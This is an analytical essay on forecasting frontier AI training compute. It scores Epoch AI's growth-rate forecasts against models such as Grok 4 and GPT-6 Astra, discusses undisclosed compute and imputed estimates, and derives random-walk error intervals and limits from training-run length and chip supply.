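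Forecasts about a company's flagship model have a different weakness, because the company chooses which model gets the name. OpenAI had historically raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT. Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at a model called GPT-5, so a forecast of GPT-5's compute depended partly on which model OpenAI chose to call GPT-5. The 100-fold step also implies different growth rates depending on the time between generations. Josh You of Epoch told the AI news outlet Transformer (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*) that a step every two years would require an unrealistic tenfold increase in capacity each year. A step every three years would require about a fivefold increase each year.

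The largest run is the best of the three targets for testing a compute trend because it is closest to the frontier series that Epoch fitted, but it is a poor indicator of the training compute of the models most people use.

### What counts as training compute

Until recently, developers of language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, as for all later stages combined. Including the later stages therefore barely changed a database's compute figures. Around September 2024, developers found ways to scale up reinforcement learning after pretraining. In this stage, a model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

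Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later stages could match the result with $20 million and $2 million, reducing total training compute by a factor of about nine. OpenAI could have applied the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks that would have taken more time, experiments and data than competition allowed.

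The later stages of training have since grown. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match pretraining after eight months, and a total that included it would be twice one that left it out. Much of this compute goes to generating attempts. Whether to count such compute accounts for the factor of 200 between the two figures for AlphaGo Zero, and the same question now arises for every reasoning model. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column and relies partly on what developers call fine-tuning, so two similar models could get different totals.

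Synthetic data also makes a model's training compute ambiguous. Suppose a model trained with 2e26 FLOP generates the training text for a smaller model, which is then trained with 5e25 FLOP. The smaller model's total is 2.5e26 FLOP if the first model's compute is included and 5e25 if it isn't. Epoch counts the compute of a pretrained model that becomes part of a new one, but treats it as an open question whether to count the compute of a model that only supplies text.

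The total excludes experiments, which use a large amount of compute. Epoch estimates from press reports and projections that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. It expects GPT-4.5's training cost slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million, which would be at most a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 spending. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. A forecast of development compute could therefore have succeeded in the same year that a forecast of final-run compute failed.

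### Scoring the 2024 rate on Grok 4

The 2024 rate has had one reasonably good test for the largest final run. The table extends that rate from the two most obvious starting points available in May 2024, using Epoch's values from that time.

| Origin | July 2025 at 4x | July 2025 at 5x | December 2026 at 4x | December 2026 at 5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2e25, March 2023) | 5.0e26 | 8.4e26 | 3.5e27 | 8.1e27 |
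| Gemini Ultra (5e25, December 2023) | 4.5e26 | 6.5e26 | 3.2e27 | 6.3e27 |

Epoch estimates that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP. The four forecasts for that month have errors between −0.05 and +0.22 orders of magnitude (OOM), and the choice of origin makes little difference. Grok 4 did not exist when Epoch published the rate, unlike GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the models used in the earlier checks.

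However, only 13 months passed between publication and outcome. OpenAI's 2018 rate of 11.5x clearly fails the test, giving a forecast 5 times too high when extrapolated from Gemini Ultra and 12 times too high from GPT-4. The 2022 paper's 2.3x rate for large-scale models gives a forecast 2.7 times too low from Gemini Ultra, which is within a factor-of-three tolerance, but 3.6 times too low from GPT-4, which is not.

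Both of the year's record-setting models also came from one company, xAI. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list puts Grok-3, from February 2025, at 4.6e26 FLOP, nearly as much as Grok 4. The record grew 5.1x per year from GPT-4 to Grok-3, and 4.0x per year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Transformer reported that some people credited xAI with a run of 1e27 FLOP, which it considered dubious, while other estimates were closer to 1e26. Without xAI, the largest figure on Epoch's list would be a speculative 1.5e26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the compute predicted by the 4x forecast would have looked about three times too high.

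### The record since Grok 4

The same rate implies a largest run of roughly 3e27 to 8e27 FLOP for December 2026. The largest known run is apparently still Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the record in a summary of findings on its website. The summary links to polling data from July 2026, so it was edited then or later, but parts of it are out of date. It lists a data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the world's largest, whereas Epoch's dashboard now lists SpaceX's Colossus 2.

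If the record really is 5e26, the forecasts that start from GPT-4 are 7 to 16 times too high. Compute would have grown 2.4x per year from GPT-4 to the present record, almost the large-scale rate that seemed too low in 2025.

Epoch's dashboard appears to contradict this, since it still gives growth of 5x per year since 2020 and carries an update date of 5 November 2026. But that date belongs to the page and not necessarily to the fit. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, quotes the same 5x, with the same doubling time of 5.2 months, from the version of February 2026. Epoch AI also writes that the trend among the top five models has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. At 5x per year, that takes 5.7 years:

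ln(10,000) / ln(5) ≈ 5.7

If growth is counted from January 2020, a factor of 10,000 would put the end of the fitted window around September 2025. A window that reached November 2026 would show growth of about 60,000-fold. The 10,000 figure is rounded, so it is only weak evidence of when the window ends, but the dashboard should not count as evidence that the trend held through 2026.

There are outside estimates for some of the missing models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is the easiest to work out. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports 100,000 graphics chips and 90 to 120 days of training, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* identifies the chips as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. These peak at about 2.5e15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. With utilisation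 of 30–50%, the lowest and highest combinations are:

100,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 2.5e15 × 0.3 ≈ 6e26 FLOP

100,000 × 120 × 86,400 × 5e15 × 0.5 ≈ 2.6e27 FLOP

The duration is the weakest input. Infobae also gives a cost of $500 million to $1 billion, but that figure is calculated from the number of chips, the number of days and an hourly price of $2.50 to $3.50, so it is not an independent check.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a speculative estimate that Anthropic's Mythos used about 1e27 FLOP of training compute. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt based this estimate on the company's overall compute supply. The article calls it roughly what Epoch's trend would predict. However, the trend extended from GPT-4 passed 1e27 FLOP between August and December 2025, so a 2026 model of that size would be somewhat below the trend.

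### Telling a slowdown from non-disclosure

A flat record for training compute could mean that developers stopped training larger models, which was a reasonable interpretation in 2025. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year and that a 1e27 FLOP run would need at least 200,000 of them for months, leaving too few for experiments and for serving customers. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning could improve models using less compute.

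But the record would look equally flat if developers trained larger models and stopped publishing the details. Epoch can only enter figures it can estimate, so the largest run it had been able to estimate would remain the record. Several kinds of evidence help distinguish the two explanations.

| Evidence | Expected in a slowdown | Expected under non-disclosure | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
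| Models without a compute figure | No particular pattern | Mostly from the largest developers | All eight on Epoch's mid-2025 list are from OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Hardware behind new flagships | No more than Grok 4's | More than Grok 4's | Astra's reported chips imply 6e26 to 2.6e27 FLOP |
| Developers' total compute | Flat, or growing mainly for experiments and customers | Growing, with a steady share for final runs | Growing fast, but the share for final runs in 2026 is uncertain |

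The first row strongly suggests non-disclosure. Epoch considers its estimates high-precision for nine of the 33 models on that list, and none of those nine models is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

The evidence in the third row rules out a general shortage of money but not a change of priorities. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing 4x per year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twenty times the estimated cost of training Grok 4. Epoch AI also finds that the record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x per year. Developers could still have used all the new capacity for experiments and running models for customers.

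The share of compute that goes to final runs is therefore the most useful missing number. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and customers combined. Multiplying these estimates by a plausible share and duration gives an upper limit for an undisclosed run. Evidence on the share comes from Epoch AI's comparison of spending on final runs with spending on all research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

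Non-disclosure and slower growth probably both played a part. Every combination of inputs for Astra gives more compute than Grok 4, so non-disclosure probably explains why the known record has not moved. But if Astra was the largest run by December 2026, the forecast of 4x growth per year from GPT-4 was 1.4 to 6 times too high, and the 5x forecast was 3.1 to 14 times too high. Growth from GPT-4 to Astra would be 2.6x to 4.0x per year. A larger run that is not publicly known would raise those rates, so we can't tell whether the 2024 forecast was right for 2026.

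Some narrower forecasts can still be judged when developers don't disclose training compute. Epoch predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and the hardware reports make this very likely true, because the comparison doesn't require a precise figure. You's forecast in late 2025 that no new pretraining run would reach 1e27 FLOP until 2027 can't be settled. Greenblatt's guess for Mythos would put it near that threshold, and Astra's total compute could exceed 1e27 FLOP even if its pretraining did not. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model was trained with both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the chip count doesn't show how the compute was split between them.

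### Why imputed values make weak test data

When a developer gives no usable details about data, hardware or cost, Epoch sometimes infers compute from how well the model performs. Epoch AI describes the procedure for language models:

1. Collect benchmark scores for models with known compute and for the undisclosed model.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.
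3. Read off the compute at which the curve reaches the undisclosed model's score.
4. Take the median across the benchmarks.

Epoch tested this method by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For example, DeepSeek-v2 used 1.0e24 FLOP, but the method gave 4.6e24. That accuracy is respectable for filling a gap in a database, but it is too low to distinguish growth of 4x per year from 5x. Forecasts that start from GPT-4 and use those two rates differ by a factor of 1.7 by July 2025, which is less than the method's average error.

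Errors that change over time distort a trend more than random ones. Developers keep learning to get better scores from the same compute, so curves fitted to older models overestimate the training compute of newer ones. Epoch declined to impute a value for Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also excludes reasoning models such as o1, whose scores partly reflect the extra compute they use when answering. Most flagship models are now reasoning models, so the method no longer covers the models that matter most for the frontier.

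Imputed figures can also be too low, as GPT-4.5 shows. Its imputed figure is 6.4e25 FLOP, about three times GPT-4's. At Grok 4's price per operation, Epoch's later cost estimates imply between 2e26 and just under 5e26 FLOP, or three to eight times the imputed figure. GPT-4.5 scored poorly for its size, so the method produced an estimate that would fit a smaller model.

Imputed values can also make the analysis circular. They are capability scores converted into FLOP, so a trend fitted to them may largely describe progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI tells users to leave them out of any study of how benchmarks relate to compute. Estimates based on a developer's resources have a similar problem. If the estimator assumes that a company with more chips trains larger models, the estimates can't be used to test whether it did. Epoch judged that GPT-4.1 exceeded 1e25 FLOP partly because OpenAI had more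 hardware by then, and Greenblatt reasoned similarly about Mythos.

Epoch's data include a field for the estimation method, so an analyst can score a forecast with and without imputed values. If the two scores lead to different verdicts, the forecast is best reported as unscored.

### Forecasts of how many models will pass a threshold

Counting the models above a fixed compute threshold seems easier than measuring the compute of the largest one, because an estimate only has to show which side of the threshold a model is on. Two groups published forecasts of this count in spring 2025. The figures below are cumulative counts of models above 1e26 FLOP.

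| Date | Forecast | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 10 | – | Epoch AI |
| Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10 to 80 (scenarios) | Epoch AI |
| Start of 2028 | 80 | – | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 | – | 45 to 148 (90% interval) | Kumar and Manning |
| Start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 (scenarios) | Epoch AI |

The forecasts are compatible. If the number of models grows at a steady rate between Epoch's figures for 2028 and 2030, there would be about 137 models at the end of 2028, near the top of Kumar and Manning's interval.

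The count so far is much less clear. Epoch's itemised list from mid-2025 has two models with estimates above 1e26, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, though its plausible range for Opus 4 runs from 5e25 to 2e26. Grok 4 brings the count to three. The outside estimates already given for GPT-4.5, Mythos and Astra would bring it to six. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, were probably sized for 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute, which would bring it to eight. This is a minimum because it leaves out every 2026 model that no one has estimated.

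Epoch AI's counting rules make its forecast harder to check. Epoch counts only models that had a new training run, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model built on it, count as one. When a company releases several versions in a year without saying which share a base model, outsiders can't apply that rule. Epoch also extrapolated only from notable models whose compute it could estimate, which were 44 of the 70 released in 2023. If that share falls, the forecast could fail on a strict reading even if developers train as many large models as Epoch expected.

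A fair score for 1 January 2027 therefore needs two counts. The firm count would include only models whose whole 90% range is above 1e26, and the possible count would include every distinct base model that could plausibly be above it. The forecast would clearly miss if the possible count were below 10 or the firm count were above 80. For the median forecast of 30, a reasonable tolerance is a factor of two, so it would miss if both counts were below 15 or both were above 60. If the firm count were 5 and the possible count 50, the forecast would be left unscored. The same method works for Kumar and Manning at the end of 2028, with limits of 45 and 148.

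Both groups also forecast how many models will be close to the largest run in training compute, but their numbers differ. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 a year within a factor of ten of the largest, staying roughly stable. In Epoch's median scenario, the number grows 11% per year to reach 11 in 2030, which implies about 7 in 2026. Epoch counts only notable models, which may explain part of the difference. Scoring either forecast requires knowing the size of the largest run. If that run is Grok 4, the cut-off is 5e25 FLOP, and if it is Astra at the top of its range, the cut-off is 2.6e26 FLOP, above every figure on Epoch's mid-2025 list except Grok-3's.

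## How forecast error grows with distance from the data

A forecast for 2031 needs a wider margin of error than one for 2027, but a fitted trend line is a poor guide to how much wider. That depends largely on whether an unusual year has a lasting effect on later years. Two common models of growth make opposite assumptions about this.

### Shocks that fade and shocks that accumulate

Let y(t) be the base-10 logarithm of the largest model's training compute in year t, and let μ be its average growth in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year. The usual log-linear fit assumes a fixed trend:

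y(t) = y(0) + μ × t + e(t)

The shock e(t) moves the value in year t off the line and has no effect on any other year. If one company trains a model ten times larger than the trend implies, the expected value for the next year is still on the line.

A random walk with drift builds each year on the last:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here n(t) is the year's shock and μ is called the drift. Written out from the start, the same process is:

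y(t) = y(0) + μ × t + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t)

Every past shock is still part of the current value, so a tenfold jump this year multiplies the expected value in every later year by ten.

Some past shocks to training compute faded and others lasted. According to Epoch AI's older estimates, no model of similar scale followed AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero in 2017 until Google's Meena in 2020, so that shock faded. GPT-4 used eight times as much compute as PaLM, and that jump lasted, since Gemini Ultra passed GPT-4 within nine months. Frontier models also stay on the same side of the straight trend line for years at a time, as one would expect if shocks accumulate.

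Farmer and Lafond chose the random walk for their study of technology costs. Most of their series were too short for standard statistical tests to distinguish the two models, but the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

### Deriving the error

A random-walk forecast starts from the latest value, not from a fitted line, and adds the estimated drift for each year of the horizon h. The estimate of the drift is the average of the last m yearly changes. When those changes are added up, all the intermediate values cancel:

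estimated μ = (y(t) − y(t − m)) / m

So this estimate depends only on the first and last values, and adding hundreds of smaller models from the years in between would not make it more precise.

The forecast error has two parts:

error = h × (true μ − estimated μ) + n(t + 1) + … + n(t + h)

The first part is the mistake in the drift, which grows in proportion to the horizon. The second is the sum of the shocks that arrive after the forecast. Suppose the shocks are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation K. The average of m changes then has variance K² / m, and multiplying it by h multiplies the variance by h². The h future shocks contribute h × K². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

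variance of the error = K² × (h + h² / m)

scale of the error = K × √(h + h² / m)

At short horizons, most of the forecast error comes from future shocks. The error from misestimating the drift grows faster, and it contributes equally when the horizon is as long as the history (h = m).

In practice K is also estimated from the same m changes, so the error divided by its estimated scale follows a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails. A 90% interval extends 1.80 times the estimated scale on either side of the forecast when m is 12, and 2.13 times when m is 5.

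### Intervals for training compute

For an illustration, take 12 yearly changes, a K of 0.3 OOM and central growth of 4.1x per year. At five years the scale is:

0.3 × √(5 + 25 / 12) ≈ 0.80 OOM

The 90% interval extends 1.80 × 0.80 = 1.43 orders of magnitude either way, a factor of 27. The last column of the table shows the range from extending only Epoch AI's confidence interval for the slope, 3.7x to 4.6x per year.

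| Years ahead | Scale of the error (OOM) | 90% interval, either way | Average growth per year within it | Slope interval only, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | factor of 3.6 | 1.1x to 15x | factor of 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.58 | factor of 11 | 1.8x to 9.1x | factor of 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.80 | factor of 27 | 2.1x to 7.9x | factor of 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.28 | factor of 200 | 2.4x to 7.0x | factor of 3 |

Over five years, the slope interval implies that compute will grow between 690-fold and 2,100-fold, while the random walk gives a range of about 43-fold to 32,000-fold. As the horizon lengthens, the range for average growth narrows because years of fast and slow growth partly cancel, but the range for the level of compute widens because a small error in average growth compounds.

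If the trend is fixed instead, Epoch's cross-validation error for frontier models, excluding the Go programs, implies a scatter of about 0.73 OOM around the line. With normal errors, a 90% interval for one frontier model would then be a factor of 16 either way. The interval would be almost as wide at one year as at five, because only the small uncertainty about the line grows with the horizon. The random walk gives a narrower interval for next year, because it starts from the latest value, and a wider one for the distant future.

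OpenAI's 2018 rate, extended from the record in Epoch's current table, overestimated GPT-4 by a factor of 180 after 5.4 years. With five yearly changes and a K of 0.3, the 90% interval at that horizon is a factor of about 140 either way, so the miss was only slightly outside it. The forecast from AlphaGo Zero was 5,300 times too high, which is far outside. The 2024 rate's success with Grok 4 also looks less impressive. Its errors were between −0.05 and +0.22 OOM, at horizons where the formula gives a scale of 0.4 to 0.5 OOM, so a considerably worse growth rate could have passed the same test.

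The factor-of-three tolerance suggested earlier for a validated trend is demanding. Under the illustrative assumptions, forecasts from the correct model would be within a factor of three after 3.5 years only about half the time. For eight in ten forecasts to be that close, K would have to be about 0.16.

### Estimating K from the record

The value 0.3 is only an illustration. A real estimate needs one value per year, and the largest known model at the end of each year is a reasonable choice. The figures for 2021 onwards come from Epoch AI's data on training clusters.

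| End of year | Largest known model | Training compute | Change (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.1e23 | – |
| 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 8.6e23 | +0.44 |
| 2022 | PaLM | 2.5e24 | +0.46 |
| 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 5.0e25 | +1.30 |
| 2024 | Gemini Ultra | 5.0e25 | 0 |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | 5.0e26 | +1.00 |

The average change is 0.64 OOM, or 4.4x per year, and the standard deviation is 0.51 OOM. Five changes are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely. If the changes are independent and normally distributed, the 90% interval for K runs from 0.33 to 1.2.

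With only these five changes as data, the five-year prediction interval extends a factor of about 2,800 above and below the central forecast of 1,600-fold growth. The bottom of the interval is therefore below today's record. A record can't decrease, so normally distributed shocks describe this series badly.

The estimate of K also depends on the date each year when the record is measured. Using 1 July of each year from 2020 to 2025 lowers K to 0.41, because GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra then fall in different years. Measuring growth over longer periods lowers K further. In Epoch's current figures, the record grew 22-fold in the three years to the start of 2018, 47-fold in the next three and 161-fold in the three after that. Under a random walk, three-year changes should vary √3 times as much as yearly ones, so these figures give a K of only 0.25.

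Three numbers are too few to prove anything, but the lower figure has a plausible explanation. Developers can't set a record every year, so a large jump tends to precede a pause, as in 2023 and 2024. When pauses offset jumps, yearly changes vary widely, but the level stays closer to its trend than a pure random walk would.

K can also be estimated from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, and they fitted two curves to this relationship. At 4.1x per year, one curve gives a K of 0.28 OOM and the other 0.47, after conversion from natural logarithms. But this rate is well beyond the data used to fit the curves. The fastest-improving technology, DNA sequencing, became about 2.3 times cheaper per year, with a K of 0.36. Transistors became 1.6 times cheaper per year, with a K of 0.10.

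| Basis for the estimate | K (OOM) | Five-year 90% interval with m = 12, either way |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year changes, 2015–2024 | 0.25 | factor of 16 |
| Relationship across other technologies | 0.28 to 0.47 | factor of 22 to 180 |
| Record on 1 July, 2020–2025 | 0.41 | factor of 90 |
| Record at year-end, 2020–2025 | 0.51 | factor of 280 |

A K of 0.3 is therefore defensible but on the optimistic side. Even the lowest estimate gives a far wider interval than the slope's confidence interval does.

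### The test on 53 technologies

To test the error formula, Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, mostly from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The collection includes transistors, solar panels, beer and milk, but they classify 39 of the 53 as chemical.

They estimated the drift and K from the five yearly changes before each possible starting year, then forecast the cost in every later year for which they had data. Five changes are too few for good forecasts, but the short window let them make many more. The data allowed 8,212 forecasts, of which they used the 6,391 with horizons of up to 20 years. They divided each error by the technology's estimated K so that they could pool technologies that improved at different speeds and with different regularity.

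Overlapping forecasts have related errors, so Farmer and Lafond checked their results against surrogate data. They generated artificial cost histories that followed the model exactly and had the same lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real ones, then ran the whole forecasting exercise on them many times. The spread of the surrogate results shows how far real errors could differ from the formula by chance if the model were true.

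The simplest version failed this check. The errors grew with the horizon in roughly the predicted way, but the average squared error was about twice the prediction, so typical errors were some 1.4 times too large. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. They let part of each shock carry over into the next year:

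yearly change = μ + v(t) + θ × v(t − 1)

With θ at 0.63, equivalent to a correlation of 0.45 between successive changes, the predicted errors matched the actual errors very well from three to 20 years ahead. At one and two years ahead, the actual errors were somewhat larger than predicted but still within the range found in the surrogate data. The whole distribution of errors was also compatible with the Student t distribution, with p-values of 0.16 to 0.21 on three measures of fit.

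Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to match the size of the errors, so part of that agreement is built in. The test is still informative, because adjusting one number could not easily have matched 20 horizons and the shape of the distribution as well. But the average of the θ values estimated from the individual series is only 0.25, which is inconsistent with the data. The larger value may compensate for something else missing from the model, and Farmer and Lafond said they could not establish that the model was correctly specified.

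Forecast errors also shrank as the window grew from 4 to 16 yearly changes, by about as much as expected if drift and volatility stay constant. At horizons beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that progress tended to be slower than forecast.

With K at 0.3, the autocorrelation correction leaves the one-year interval in the compute example almost unchanged. It widens the five-year interval from a factor of 27 to a factor of 74, and the ten-year interval from a factor of 200 to a factor of about 1,200.

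### Fixed trends and production data

An earlier study of much the same data, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), used fixed trends. It compared six formulas on 62 technologies, again by simulating past forecasts. Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, did best. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage per year, was close behind.

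If shocks faded completely, errors around a fixed line should grow only slowly with the forecast horizon. In the data, the square root of the logarithmic error instead grew steadily, by about 0.025 per year. For example, Nagy and colleagues' forecast for solar electricity, based on prices up to 2009, had an expected error of a factor of 2 in either direction for 2020 and about 5 for 2030.

The same forecast shows a weakness of fixed lines. Solar prices had recently risen above the trend, so the forecast begins with a sharp first-year drop back to the line. Nagy and colleagues preferred fixed lines partly because they gave more stable errors than starting from the last value. Farmer and Lafond, using a similar dataset, found that starting from the last value was more accurate.

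Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, extended the error formula to Wright's law, using 51 of the 53 technologies. Their forecasts assumed that future production was known, which it would not be in a real forecast. Even so, Wright's law only slightly outperformed a constant yearly decline in cost, because cumulative production had grown so smoothly that it added little information beyond the date.

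The three studies are not independent confirmations, because Farmer and Lafond each worked on at least two of them and all three draw on the same database. Lafond and colleagues also warn that their series come from the literature on falling costs, which probably biases the sample strongly and limits how far the results apply elsewhere.

### How far unit costs resemble training budgets

Forecasters often cite such technologies as a reason to trust extrapolation in AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that extrapolation has done reasonably well in adjacent domains such as Moore's law. That is fair, but Farmer and Lafond showed that the size of the errors was predictable, not that the errors were small. Their formula also may not apply to training compute, for several reasons.

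Farmer and Lafond selected technologies with hindsight. They judged whether each one was improving from its full history, including the years they then forecast. This rule excluded nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% per year, and crude oil. It could also have excluded a technology that improved at first and then stalled, even though a forecaster at the time would have had no warning. Farmer and Lafond found that removing half the technologies at random made little difference, but that check doesn't measure the effect of cases that were never included. Intervals calibrated only on technologies that kept improving are probably too narrow for a trend that might stop.

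Training compute is a quantity, so it resembles production more than cost. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond write that production seems more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential trend. A forecast of nuclear output made in 1980 from production alone would have been far too optimistic, and the growth of wind power changed abruptly around 1988. In Lafond and colleagues' data, yearly changes in production were about 12 times as variable as changes in cost for wind turbines, but production was steadier than cost for transistors.

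Training compute differs from unit costs mainly because companies decide how much compute to buy. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to increased spending and less of it to better hardware. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4x per year since 2016. Unit costs fall through many small improvements at many firms, and few of those improvements are undone. But a handful of executives can double or freeze a training budget, and their decisions may well coincide because their companies watch one another. If no general freeze has yet occurred, we can learn little from past yearly changes about the size of such shocks.

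Epoch AI's scenarios offer a comparison that does not depend on the random walk. For the 2030 cluster behind the largest run, Epoch considered investment of between $30 billion and $1 trillion, a 33-fold range, though elsewhere in the same report it describes its uncertainty about investment as spanning a factor of about 300. These ranges extend by factors of about 6 and 17 either side of their geometric midpoints, before adding the uncertainty about hardware and training time. The illustrative interval of a factor of 27 either way at five years is therefore not absurdly wide. Epoch considers its projections less reliable beyond 2030.

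The autocorrelation correction transfers less well to the compute record. Many of the cost series are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk over each year is enough to create positive correlation between successive changes. A year-end record is a single value, so it lacks this source of correlation, and its jumps and pauses push the correlation toward negative values. The correlation is about −0.7 in the five changes since 2020, but five values are too few to establish even its sign. The uncorrected formula is probably the better starting point for the record. A broader measure, such as the average compute of each year's ten largest models, might behave more like the cost data.

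All these intervals assume constant average growth, so a wrong choice of curve would add error. Widening them to allow for a permanent change in the growth rate would require a judgement about how often such changes happen, and the compute series contains only a few possible examples.

More years of data would normally settle some of this, but the newest ones are missing. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Fabricio F., 2026) examined 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and found no training-compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Treating the record as unchanged in 2026 could therefore distort the estimates of both the drift and K.

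## Forecasting from the causes of compute growth

The compute record lacks the newest values, but outsiders can still see chip sales and building sites. A forecaster could therefore try to predict training compute from its causes instead of its past. The usual starting point is the hardware formula for estimating a single run's compute, which multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed, their utilisation and the run's duration. The yearly growth factor of training compute is therefore the product of the growth factors of these four inputs. Epoch AI fitted separate trends to three of them, using top-10 frontier models since 2018.

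| Factor | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of growth (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 40% |
| Duration | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27% |

Epoch had utilisation estimates for only 22 models. These suggested that utilisation grew by about 1.1x per year, but Epoch left it out of the breakdown. The three growth factors in the breakdown multiply to 3.6x per year, less than the 4.2x that Epoch measured directly. Epoch attributes the gap to missing data, since each trend draws on different models, though rising utilisation would close most of it.

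*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers machines instead of models, and its results are consistent with this account. The performance of leading systems grew about 2.5x per year, with 1.6x from more chips and 1.6x from better ones. That leaves about 1.7x per year of the growth in training compute for longer runs and higher utilisation, which matches the product of Epoch's separate estimates for those two factors.

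### A steady total with a part that must stop

Training runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely. If their length grows 1.53x per year, a three-month run becomes a two-year run in about five years. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues argued in *The longest training run* (2022) that runs were likely to last less than 14–15 months. A competitor who starts later can use better chips and algorithms, so a developer planning a longer run would do better to wait.

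The simplest version of the argument has a developer with a fixed release date who chooses when to start. If technology improves at a continuous rate g, a run of length L achieves effective compute proportional to:

L × e^(−g × L)

Multiplying by L rewards a longer run, and the exponential penalises an early commitment to older technology. The product is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI later put algorithmic progress at 3x per year and the improvement in hardware price-performance at 1.35x, which gives:

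best length = 12 / ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 8.6 months

Epoch also found that the length of training runs had grown 1.4x per year since 2020 among frontier language models (top 5). At that rate, it would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If total compute grows 5x per year until then and no other factor grows faster to compensate, growth would fall to 5 / 1.4, or about 3.6x per year. Compute would then grow about 160-fold over the next four years instead of 625-fold. Tests of the trend in total compute alone could not have revealed this slowdown in advance, because the total would have grown steadily until the slowdown began.

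Growth need not fall, though. Epoch points out that developers could respond by using more chips, either in larger clusters or across several sites. The limit is also not strict, since a run 50% longer than the best length loses only 9% of its effective compute under the formula above, and a run twice the best length loses 26%.

The exact limit on run length is also uncertain. It would be 12 months if algorithmic progress were 2x per year, and under six months if it were 6x. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, an outside critique, calculates a limit of 42.6 months in the most basic version of the model, which counts only hardware progress. The one recent data point also fits the trend poorly. Press reports say GPT-6 Astra trained for 90 to 120 days, about half as long as expected if run lengths were growing towards 8.6 months in May 2027. If those reports are right and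 other developers' runs were similarly short, run length stopped growing well before the limit.

### When one run would need every chip

The number of chips has a limit too. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows 5x per year, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5x. If sales keep growing at that rate, the installed stock soon grows at nearly the same rate. The largest run's claim on world capacity then doubles every year:

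years until the limit = ln(limit / starting share) / ln(5 / 2.5)

A rough starting share comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s were operating at the end of 2025, assuming that buyers took three months to install them. An H100 peaks at about 1e15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, all of them together could perform the following in 90 days:

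16e6 × 1e15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 5e28 FLOP

A training run the size of Grok 4's (5e26 FLOP) would have needed 1% of that. The table shows when the share would reach three possible limits, starting from 1% at the end of 2025.

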